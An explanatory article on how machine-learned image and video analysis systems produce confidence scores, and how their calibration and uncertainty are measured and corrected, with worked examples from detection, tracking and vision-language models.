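# Measuring uncertainty and trust in machine-learned image and video analysis

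## What these systems output and what can be wrong with it

Machine-learned image and video analysis uses programs that learn from examples to describe what a camera has recorded, such as which objects are in view, where they are, how they move and what people are doing. These programs count traffic, steer vehicles, read medical scans and monitor building sites, often with nobody checking each result. Most of them attach a confidence score to their output, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be one. A wrong result can have a high score. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a Baltimore County school raised an alert over a student with a bag of crisps. The system's confidence was 90%, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

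### From pixels to an alert

A street camera records ten seconds of video in which a man in a dark coat walks along the pavement, passes behind a parked van, comes out on the other side and falls at the kerb. At 25 frames a second, the clip contains 250 still pictures. In ordinary high definition, each picture is a grid of about two million pixels, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. None of these roughly six million numbers labels a pixel as part of the man or part of the van.

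For each frame, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "van") and a confidence score. Some detectors return a mask instead of a box, which marks the exact pixels that belong to the object. The final list is much shorter than the set of candidates the detector considers. Conventional detectors hold 300 or even 900 candidate regions per image, according to *LMM-Det* (2025), a study of object detection with language-based models. A cut-off on the confidence score usually determines which candidates are kept.

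A tracker then links the boxes across frames and gives each object an identity number, so the same man is number 7 in both frame 1 and frame 200. The sequence of positions under one number is a track. Next, an action recogniser divides the video into time segments and labels the action in each. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review of systems that monitor people carrying out step-by-step tasks, defines action detection this way. For the man, the recogniser might return "walking" from 0 to 7 seconds and "falling" from 7 to 8.5 seconds. Finally, a rule checks the label, compares its score with a threshold, and sends an alert to somebody's screen, such as "person fallen, camera 12, 0.91".

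Products often merge some of these stages. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model whose detector and tracker share one image encoder. The user types a noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model returns a mask and an identity for every match in the video.

### How a score comes about

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into scores. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

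score of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Suppose the logits for one box are 2 for "person", 1 for "mannequin" and 0 for "dog". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −7 and −8 give the same three scores as logits of 3, 2 and 1. The scores add up to 1 whatever the picture contains. If the only classes are person, mannequin and dog, a picture of a shopping trolley still gets scores for those three that total 1. Detectors commonly have a "background" class for such cases, but it does not always work. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) converted a photograph to greyscale and ran a standard detector on it. The detector labelled plates of food as persons,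 with confidences of 77% and 81%.

SAM 3 works on one phrase at a time and has no other classes to compare. It gives each candidate a single logit, *z*, for whether it matches the phrase. Yes-or-no logits are usually converted to scores with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which would turn a logit of 2 into 0.88. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) gives this function for the model's pixel masks. SAM 3 also computes a presence score, which estimates whether the thing is anywhere in the picture, and multiplies it by each candidate's score to get the final score. A candidate with a score of 0.9 in a picture with a presence score of 0.5 ends at 0.45, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes it.

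Different detectors compute their scores in different ways, so the scores are not on one scale. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tried a range of cut-offs on several older detectors and kept the best for each, which was 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. At those cut-offs, a box scored 0.18 would be kept with YOLO-World but discarded with OWLv2. A score of 0.91 means "right 91 times in 100" only if the model is calibrated, which the softmax formula does not guarantee.

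### Counting right and wrong

Counting errors requires a rule for when a box is good enough. The usual measure is the overlap between the detector's box and the true box, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the man is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the overlap is 0.67. If the detector's box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the overlap drops to 0.43.

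*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detection errors, describes the standard rule for judging predicted boxes. A box is a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps the true object by more than 0.5, and each object can match only one box. Every other box is a false positive.

Three rates follow from such counts. Precision is the fraction of the system's positive outputs that are correct. Recall is the fraction of the real cases that the system finds. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Suppose the fall alarm runs on 10,000 ten-second clips, of which 20 contain a fall:

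| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No fall | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 100/9,980, or 1%. Precision is 18/118, or 15%, because falls are so rare that false alarms from 1% of the harmless clips far outnumber the detected falls. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as right on 99% of clips, even though the guard at the screen gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Some writers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alerts that are false, which here is 85%, so the figure is ambiguous unless its denominator is given. For boxes, the rate has no natural denominator because an image has countless places that contain no object, so people count false alarms per image or per hour instead.

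Field data seldom include counts of every outcome. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 live facial-recognition alerts in its September 2025 annual report and classed ten as false, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*. By the force's own classification, precision was 99.5%, but these figures don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes a trial of a safety-monitoring system on ten cameras. The system found 89 confirmed violations, compared with 32 found by the site's inspectors, and made seven wrong identifications, but nobody knows how many violations both missed.

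Precision and recall also change with the cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more real objects but lets in more false ones. Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off falls, with 1 as the best value. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) measured the effect of an early cut-off in traffic scenes. Keeping low-score detections raised AP by 0.067 for pedestrians and by 0.010 for cars, so a strict cut-off harms pedestrian detection more. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Carion and colleagues therefore distrust it as a guide to practical use, and in their own benchmark they count only predictions above 0.5.

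### Kinds of error

For detectors, Bolya and colleagues sort every mistake into six types by overlap and class:

| Error | Overlap with a true object | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.5 or more | wrong |
| Misplaced box | 0.1 to 0.5 | right |
| Wrong label and misplaced box | 0.1 to 0.5 | wrong |
| Duplicate | 0.5 or more, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | right |
| Background taken for an object | 0.1 or less with every object | any |
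| Missed object | no box accounts for it | none |

Whether the label or the location matters more depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that in a tumour scan the label matters more than the exact location, which a doctor can correct by hand. A robot's gripper, however, needs the location. The score on a box usually covers only the class. Valdenegro-Toro observed in 2021 that most leading detectors gave no uncertainty for the box's position, so a badly placed edge appeared as certain as a well-placed one.

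Trackers inherit all of these errors and add errors of association. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020), a paper on measuring tracking quality, defines an identity switch as a correct detection whose identity number differs from the one the same object had at its previous correct detection. In the street clip, the man goes behind the van as number 7 and comes out as number 12. This counts as one switch however long the new number lasts, even if he stays number 12 for the remaining 150 frames. It is worse for anyone who reads the output if number 7 passes to a woman who walks out from behind the van.

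Often no score reveals this error. Luiten and colleagues note that two of the most common tracking benchmarks, MOTChallenge and KITTI, do not require trackers to output any confidence scores. If a benchmark requires a score for each track, the average of the box scores can be used. That average stays high on a track that starts on the man and ends on the woman, because every box contains a person.

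An action recogniser can choose the wrong action or the wrong time span. *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) describes a tool that separates boundary errors from wrong labels and sorts the wrong labels by whether they keep the right object ("close door" for "open door") or the right verb. Overlap can be measured for time spans too. If the fall lasts from 7.0 to 8.5 seconds and the system marks 6.0 to 8.0, the two share 1 of the 2.5 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.4. In the *MonitorVLM-v2* trial, the model had trouble telling a slowly moving vehicle from one that stood idling, which led to wrong labels in the category "driving with door open", and it sometimes mistook work near a conveyor belt for a breach of the fall-protection rules.

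For events, even the reference labels can be unreliable. *Cog-VADU* (2026) re-examined the human labels in two video collections that researchers use to test the detection of abnormal events. For example, when someone threw an object, an explosion followed and people fled, the labels sometimes marked only the cause and sometimes only the effect. When an act recurred, they often marked it only once. A system that correctly flags the whole sequence can therefore lose points for the parts the labels missed.

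### How an early error travels

Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input and usually cannot detect that something is missing. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the detector's score for a pedestrian falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as other people block the view. Most trackers at the time discarded every box that scored below a cut-off such as 0.5, so the pedestrian's track ended even though the detector had still produced a box. Zhang and colleagues call such errors irreversible. They keep the low-scoring boxes and accept those that lie where an existing track should be, based on its motion. This change reduced identity switches in an existing tracker, CenterTrack, from 528 to 144 on validation videos from the MOTChallenge series.

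An experiment by Carion and colleagues shows how much tracking depends on the earlier detection stage. On one set of test videos, the full SAM 3 scored 58.0 out of 100 on a variant of the HOTA measure. Replacing its tracker with a simpler one lowered the score to 55.7, while replacing its detector lowered it to 30.1. No tracker can follow an object that the detector did not find, though the gap here is extreme because the substitute detector handles this benchmark's unusual phrases poorly.

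Suppose the detector, tracker and action recogniser are each right in 95% of cases and their mistakes are independent. All three are then right in about 86% of cases. The alert shows only the last score, 0.91, which the recogniser computed from the pixels along the track. If the track has slipped to the woman, the recogniser may correctly detect a fall, but the alert still names the wrong person. In practice, mistakes are not independent, because darkness or a parked van can disrupt every stage at once. Joining tracks across cameras adds another step that can fail.

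### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so one model can replace most of the chain by answering a question such as "Has anyone fallen in this clip?" It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A confidence for the answer can come from two places.

A model's confidence can be read from the text it writes or from the probability it computes for each token before choosing it. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) prints a prompt for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 to output the corners of a box and a "confidence" between 0.0 and 1.0. The model writes that number the way it writes any other word. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, instead used token probabilities. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and applied the softmax to the logits of the option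 letters. The multiple-choice format matters because in a free answer the probability for the same observation is spread over "man", "person" and "pedestrian". The softmax also makes the scores for the options sum to 1, whereas a model that states its confidence in text may write 80% beside two options.

A model's token probability and its stated confidence often disagree, and neither is always the better guide to whether an answer is right. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave right answers a higher token probability than wrong ones about 90% of the time. It stated higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better, at 72% compared with 57% for token probability.

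A model's stated confidence also may not reflect the reasoning that precedes it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined points where a model interrupts its own reasoning with words like "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these, the confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B changed by no more than 0.02. In one case the model corrected itself six times, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10. When the researchers blocked its access to all of its reasoning, its confidence went up. The study tested small models, and the largest current ones may behave differently.

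These models also make different errors from conventional detectors. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted 1,000 answers by hand and found that confident mistakes came mostly from the model describing things that were not in the image. Omissions are harder to repair. A conventional detector produces several hundred weak candidates, which ByteTrack uses to recover missed objects. The model in *LMM-Det* at first wrote out about seven boxes per image, the average in its training data, so ByteTrack has no weak candidates to use.

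### Three separate questions

Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate measure how often the system is right on average for the kind of footage in the test. They depend on both the system and the place where it is used. The same software would have higher precision with a camera over a hospital entrance, where people fall more often.

The 15% is an average over clear and murky views, so it does not show whether the one alert on the guard's screen is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, Stracuzzi, Chen and colleagues (2017) imagine training the same classifier many times on different samples of the data. For one picture, all the copies agree. For another, half give a high probability and half a low one. If the answer is correct for both pictures, the usual measures score them the same, so a lucky guess cannot be distinguished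 from a consistently correct response.

How a person should respond to an alert depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the score. If an alert has a 15% chance of being real, it makes sense to look at the live picture, which takes a few seconds. Sending an ambulance to every such alert would waste about five journeys in six. But if the camera has gone dark and nobody can look, sending one may be right.

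## When a confidence score is a probability

A guard who reads "person fallen, camera 12, 0.91" could weigh the cost of a wasted ambulance against the chance that someone is hurt, if 0.91 were that chance. It is if the model is calibrated, which means that among all outputs with the same score, the fraction that are right equals the score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

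P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every *c* from 0 to 1.

If a confidence score is a probability, about 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be right. This test applies to groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of one prediction at 0.7, which is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven are right.

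The usual test checks only the highest score. If an action recogniser gives 0.70 to "sitting down", 0.25 to "falling" and 0.05 to "walking", the test checks only the 0.70. But a nurse who would look in on anyone with a one-in-four chance of having fallen also needs the 0.25 to be accurate. Lane describes stricter versions that check each class separately or all the scores together.

### Expected calibration error

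Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where the points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they rise above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

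ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. Anyone who acts only on scores of 0.9 faces a gap of 0.1, twice the ECE. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is also 0.1.

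### Why calibration is not enough

In the fall-alarm example, 20 of 10,000 clips contained a fall. A program that ignored the video and gave every clip a 0.002 probability of a fall would be perfectly calibrated on those clips. It would also be useless, because it would give a clip of a fall the same probability as a clip of an empty pavement.

Two other measures penalise this. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability of "yes", and let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

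Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Log loss = average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both. Suppose half of a set of pictures contain a person. One model gives every picture a score of 0.5. Another gives half the pictures 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and a person appears in 90% of the pictures scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1.

| Model's scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
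|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The Brier score and the log loss differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.3. At 0.999 confidence, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9.

Both are proper losses, which means that a model gets its best expected result by stating the true probability. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) restates an older finding from forecasting research that any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder that no adjustment of the scores can remove. If "yes" stands for "the prediction is right", the 200 predictions above have a Brier score of 0.205. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 would calibrate them perfectly and lower the Brier score to 0.200. Almost all of the loss comes from the model's inability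 to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and reducing that part takes a better model or better pictures.

### How bins and small samples distort the figure

An ECE computed from test data is an estimate, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two sources of error in it. First, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 predictions at 0.82, 45 of them correct, and 50 at 0.88, 40 of them correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every score in it is off by 0.08.

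The second is chance, which usually pushes the figure up. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.8, exactly eight are right only about 30% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap, and gaps from different bins cannot cancel out because the formula ignores their signs.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time. The measured expected calibration error (ECE) was well above zero. In another simulation, they found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 samples, and that with fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10% can be detected reliably. A hospital with 300 labelled clips from its own cameras therefore cannot confirm a vendor's claim that the ECE is 0.02.

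Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how the bins are drawn. Most image classifiers give mostly high scores, so bins of equal width leave nearly every case in the top bin. Roelofs and colleagues got smaller estimation errors with bins that each hold the same number of predictions. This matters in practice because people use ECE to choose a method for correcting scores. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as choosing by the researchers' best estimate of the true error for only three of ten models, compared with seven for their improved version.

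Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the scores on one part of the data and measure how much it lowers a specially constructed loss on the rest. An imperfect correction removes only part of the error, so their estimate is too low on average. They also prove that even in a very simple setting, no estimator is unbiased.

If the calculation pools different groups of inputs, more data will not reveal a gap between them. For example, if a model's scores are too high at night and too low by day, the errors can cancel out and produce a perfect reliability diagram. Lane describes a variant that splits each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen to differ in accuracy as much as possible, but it needs information about the inputs as well as the scores.

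### Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax.

| | Logits after division | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| *T* = 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The top score falls from 0.87 to 0.67, but the predicted label, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order. A temperature below 1 raises the top score instead, which suits an underconfident model.

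To find *T*, an engineer runs the finished model on labelled images it did not train on, saves the logits, and searches for the temperature that gives the lowest log loss. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second. The model then uses that *T* for every new image. The method needs logits, so it does not apply directly to a confidence that a vision-language model writes out as text.

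A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of errors. In the 200 predictions above, the scores of 0.9 were too high and the scores of 0.6 were right. With two classes, a temperature that lowered 0.9 to 0.8 would also lower 0.6 to 0.56. Isotonic regression can lower the 0.9 and leave the 0.6 unchanged. It fits a step function from raw scores to corrected ones. Its only constraint is that the function never decreases, so a higher raw score never ends up below a lower one. It needs only the scores, but its extra flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise in a small sample.

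Guo and colleagues compared calibration methods on a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.050, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.013. A more flexible method, with a parameter for every pair of classes, raised it to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-out images.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

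The networks that Guo and colleagues tested were mostly overconfident. On the same 100-class photographs, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 0.049, less than a third of the 110-layer network's, though it was less accurate. Guo and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the log loss, which networks minimise during training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

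The problem looked smaller four years later, when *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on data similar to their training data. They became more overconfident as the data differed more from it.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error, underconfidence, in newer networks. They tested three established classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a tenth of the test images to fit the recalibration and the rest to measure it, with 15 bins of equal size.

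On these familiar images, the newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, and the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, making ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves did even better.

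The researchers then used 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five were made by applying 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The other two contain real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new pictures collected by repeating the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures selected because a ResNet misclassified them.

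As the damage got worse, all six networks made more mistakes. ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall to two offsetting errors, because the newer networks started with confidence that was too low and a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. This offset is a fortunate coincidence, and a larger shift could raise the newer networks' ECE instead.

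Recalibration removes the margin that keeps an underconfident network from becoming overconfident when its accuracy drops. Suppose such a network is right 90% of the time on clear images when its score is 0.8. Recalibration on those images turns the 0.8 into 0.9. In thick fog, the same raw score is right only 78% of the time, so the raw score is off by 0.02 and the recalibrated one by 0.12. EVA showed this pattern. Compared with using its raw scores, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. Every other recalibration method tested also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate, while ConvNeXt's improved there and worsened only on ImageNet-A. For ResNet and the Vision Transformer, recalibration still helped on both sets of real photographs.

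The pattern did not carry over to medical images, where the age of the design no longer mattered. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 109,309 retinal scans and 5,586 chest X-rays of children. ResNet and ConvNeXt, convolutional networks that scan an image with small filters, were more accurate and better calibrated on all four collections than the Vision Transformer and BEiT, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but helped less on the other three collections. When the researchers artificially damaged the skin images, calibration error rose with the number of mistakes in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

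Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from how the newer networks were trained, particularly their pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from their design, but they did not test this by changing one factor at a time. The Vision Transformer in their "older" group had also been pretrained on a version of the larger ImageNet collection, so pretraining data alone is unlikely to explain the underconfidence. The newer group consists of three networks published in 2022 and 2023, too few and too old to show how the classifiers of 2026 behave. The experiments do show that a network cannot be assumed to be overconfident, so before its scores are adjusted, it has to be tested on images like those it will analyze to find out whether they are too high or too low.

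### What "correct" means for a detector

Unlike a classifier's label, a detector's box can be partly right. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted ECE to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, which gives the detection ECE, or D-ECE. Its value depends on how much a box must overlap the true object to count as correct. Suppose a detector gives ten boxes a score of 0.8. If eight of them overlap the true object by more than 0.5, the scores are calibrated at that threshold. If only five overlap by more than 0.75, the same scores are 0.3 too high at the stricter threshold.

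Overlap is also harsher on small objects. If a box 100 pixels wide is two pixels too far to the right, its overlap is 0.96. For a box four pixels wide, the same error gives 0.33 and the detection counts as false. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people filmed by drones in infrared, argues that the overlap test is unreliable at this size and that using it in training leads the detector to learn the wrong scores. It replaces overlap with a measure of distance between boxes that does not depend on their size. Measuring calibration separately by object size is still useful for objects of ordinary size. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors with similar calibration on small objects and found that one was better calibrated on medium-sized ones, although both had the same average precision there.

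The original 2020 study sorted boxes by horizontal and vertical position, width and height as well as by score. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 cells, so the small-sample problem returns.

Errors in the reference labels also affect the result. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed images from four standard collections, including COCO, the most common test for detectors, and found objects missing from the original labels. When a detector finds a person the annotators overlooked, the test counts a false positive, which makes a justified score look overconfident.

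D-ECE treats a box that just passes the overlap test the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore proposed a location-aware calibration error, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes:

target confidence = precision × average overlap

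If a detector assigns ten boxes a confidence of 0.8, and eight are correct with an average overlap of 0.75, the target confidence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The D-ECE is 0 because the confidence matches the fraction of correct boxes, but the location-aware error is 0.2 because the confidence exceeds the target by that amount. The calculation uses 25 confidence bins for each class and then averages the error over the classes, so that common objects do not dominate.

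A score that meets this target is no longer the probability that the detection is right. A value of 0.6 could mean that the object is certainly there but the box is loose, or that the box would be tight but the object may not be there. A robot's gripper needs both a real object and a tight box, so the combined score may suit it. For a fall alarm, the chance that the person exists matters more, and D-ECE comes closer to checking that chance. Neither measure gives a range for where the edges of the box might be, which needs its own kind of calibration.

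### How detector calibration was mismeasured

The number of boxes a detector returns can distort either measure. Oksuz and colleagues showed this by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a confidence of 0, which are perfectly calibrated because they are always wrong. If ten real boxes have an average gap of 0.2, adding 90 dummies can bring the average down to 0.02. In the experiment, the location-aware error fell while average precision did not change. Real detectors also return many more boxes than there are objects. On COCO, where an image has 7.3 labelled objects on average, one common detector returned 86.4 boxes per image. Oksuz and colleagues recommend discarding low-confidence boxes before measuring calibration, with a cut-off chosen for each detector.

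Most earlier studies measured D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.30. Using this method, *Cal-DETR* (2023) reported that building calibration into a detector's training worked better than correcting the scores afterwards. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found three reasons to doubt this method.

The cut-off of 0.30 favoured the new method, Cal-DETR, which had the lowest error there but did worse than temperature scaling at every other cut-off tested. Earlier studies had also fitted the recalibration on a different collection of photographs from the one used in the test. Isotonic regression fitted this way gave a D-ECE of 0.142, worse than the uncorrected detector's 0.128. When fitted on held-out COCO images, it gave 0.013, compared with 0.087 for Cal-DETR. In the original comparison on a small collection of street scenes, the ordinary detector had not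 been trained for long enough. Its D-ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.084 for Cal-DETR. With longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector reached 0.029 and Cal-DETR 0.040.

The choice of measure still decides which detector looks calibrated. These are results from Kuzucu and colleagues on COCO, all with the same underlying detector:

| | D-ECE | Location-aware error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.128 | 0.132 |
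| Cal-DETR | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to precision | 0.013 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to precision and overlap | 0.102 | 0.089 |

The correction that nearly eliminated one error made the other larger than it was without correction. A vendor's statement that a detector "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure, the overlap threshold and the cut-off. Kuzucu and Oksuz worked at the same company and were promoting their own measures, but a separate study, *Correctness Metric Matters*, accepts their criticism. There is still no single standard measure, and *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D detection for vehicles, reports both.

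Recalibrated detectors also sometimes have trouble with unfamiliar images. Kuzucu and colleagues used a version of the location-aware error that compares confidence directly with overlap. Isotonic regression lowered this error from 0.185 to 0.100 on street scenes with added fog, but raised it slightly, from 0.164 to 0.172, on everyday photographs from another collection.

None of these errors counts the objects a detector misses, because a missed object has no box and so no score. A detector that marked one obvious pedestrian with confidence 1 and missed nine others would have a D-ECE of 0. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore report calibration alongside a separate accuracy measure that combines missed objects, false boxes and poor placement. For Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, the location-aware error after recalibration was 0.067. The score on an individual box still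 differed from its actual overlap by 0.193 on average, and the detector missed 22.7% of the objects.

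## Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

A calibrated score of 0.5 means that the answer is right half the time, but it does not indicate the source of the uncertainty. Suppose a camera at a car park entrance reads number plates and labels vehicles. On one plate, blur has smeared a character that could be an 8 or a 9, and the model gives each digit 0.5. Training on more plates would not help, because the image has lost the detail that distinguishes the two digits. This is data (aleatoric) uncertainty. Then a cargo tricycle, a vehicle absent from the training images, drives in under clear light, and the model gives 0.5 to "van" and 0.5 to "motorcycle". This is model (epistemic) uncertainty, and it would shrink if engineers added the new class and a few hundred labelled pictures of it.

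A second photograph may resolve the uncertainty about the plate, while the uncertainty about the tricycle is a reason to collect training data. A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% with too little data to rely on the figure.

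### Splitting the total

The usual way to separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model is to compare several models trained on the same task. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) likens the models to doctors. If every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, the case itself is unclear, which corresponds to uncertainty in the data. If the doctors confidently give contradictory diagnoses, they lack knowledge that would settle the matter, which corresponds to uncertainty in the model.

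Entropy puts numbers on this. For class probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ),

measured in bits. With two classes, it is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when one class has probability 1. At 99/1 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bit. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents data uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model removes any doubt about which model is right, so whatever entropy remains in its prediction comes from the data. The formula averages over all the members because nobody knows which one to fix. The mutual information represents model uncertainty. It is the average number of bits someone would learn about the label by being told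 which member is right.

All three ensembles below average 50/50 between an 8 and a 9:

| Members' probabilities for "8" | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.53 bit |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |

### Four ways to make the estimates

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains the same network several times on the same images, each time with different random starting weights and a different image order. Each new image then goes through all the trained networks. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks in about 20 minutes each on one data-centre processor, and their ensemble takes five times as much computation to run as one network. A variant called the shallow ensemble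 needs less computation because it shares most of the network and repeats only the output layers.

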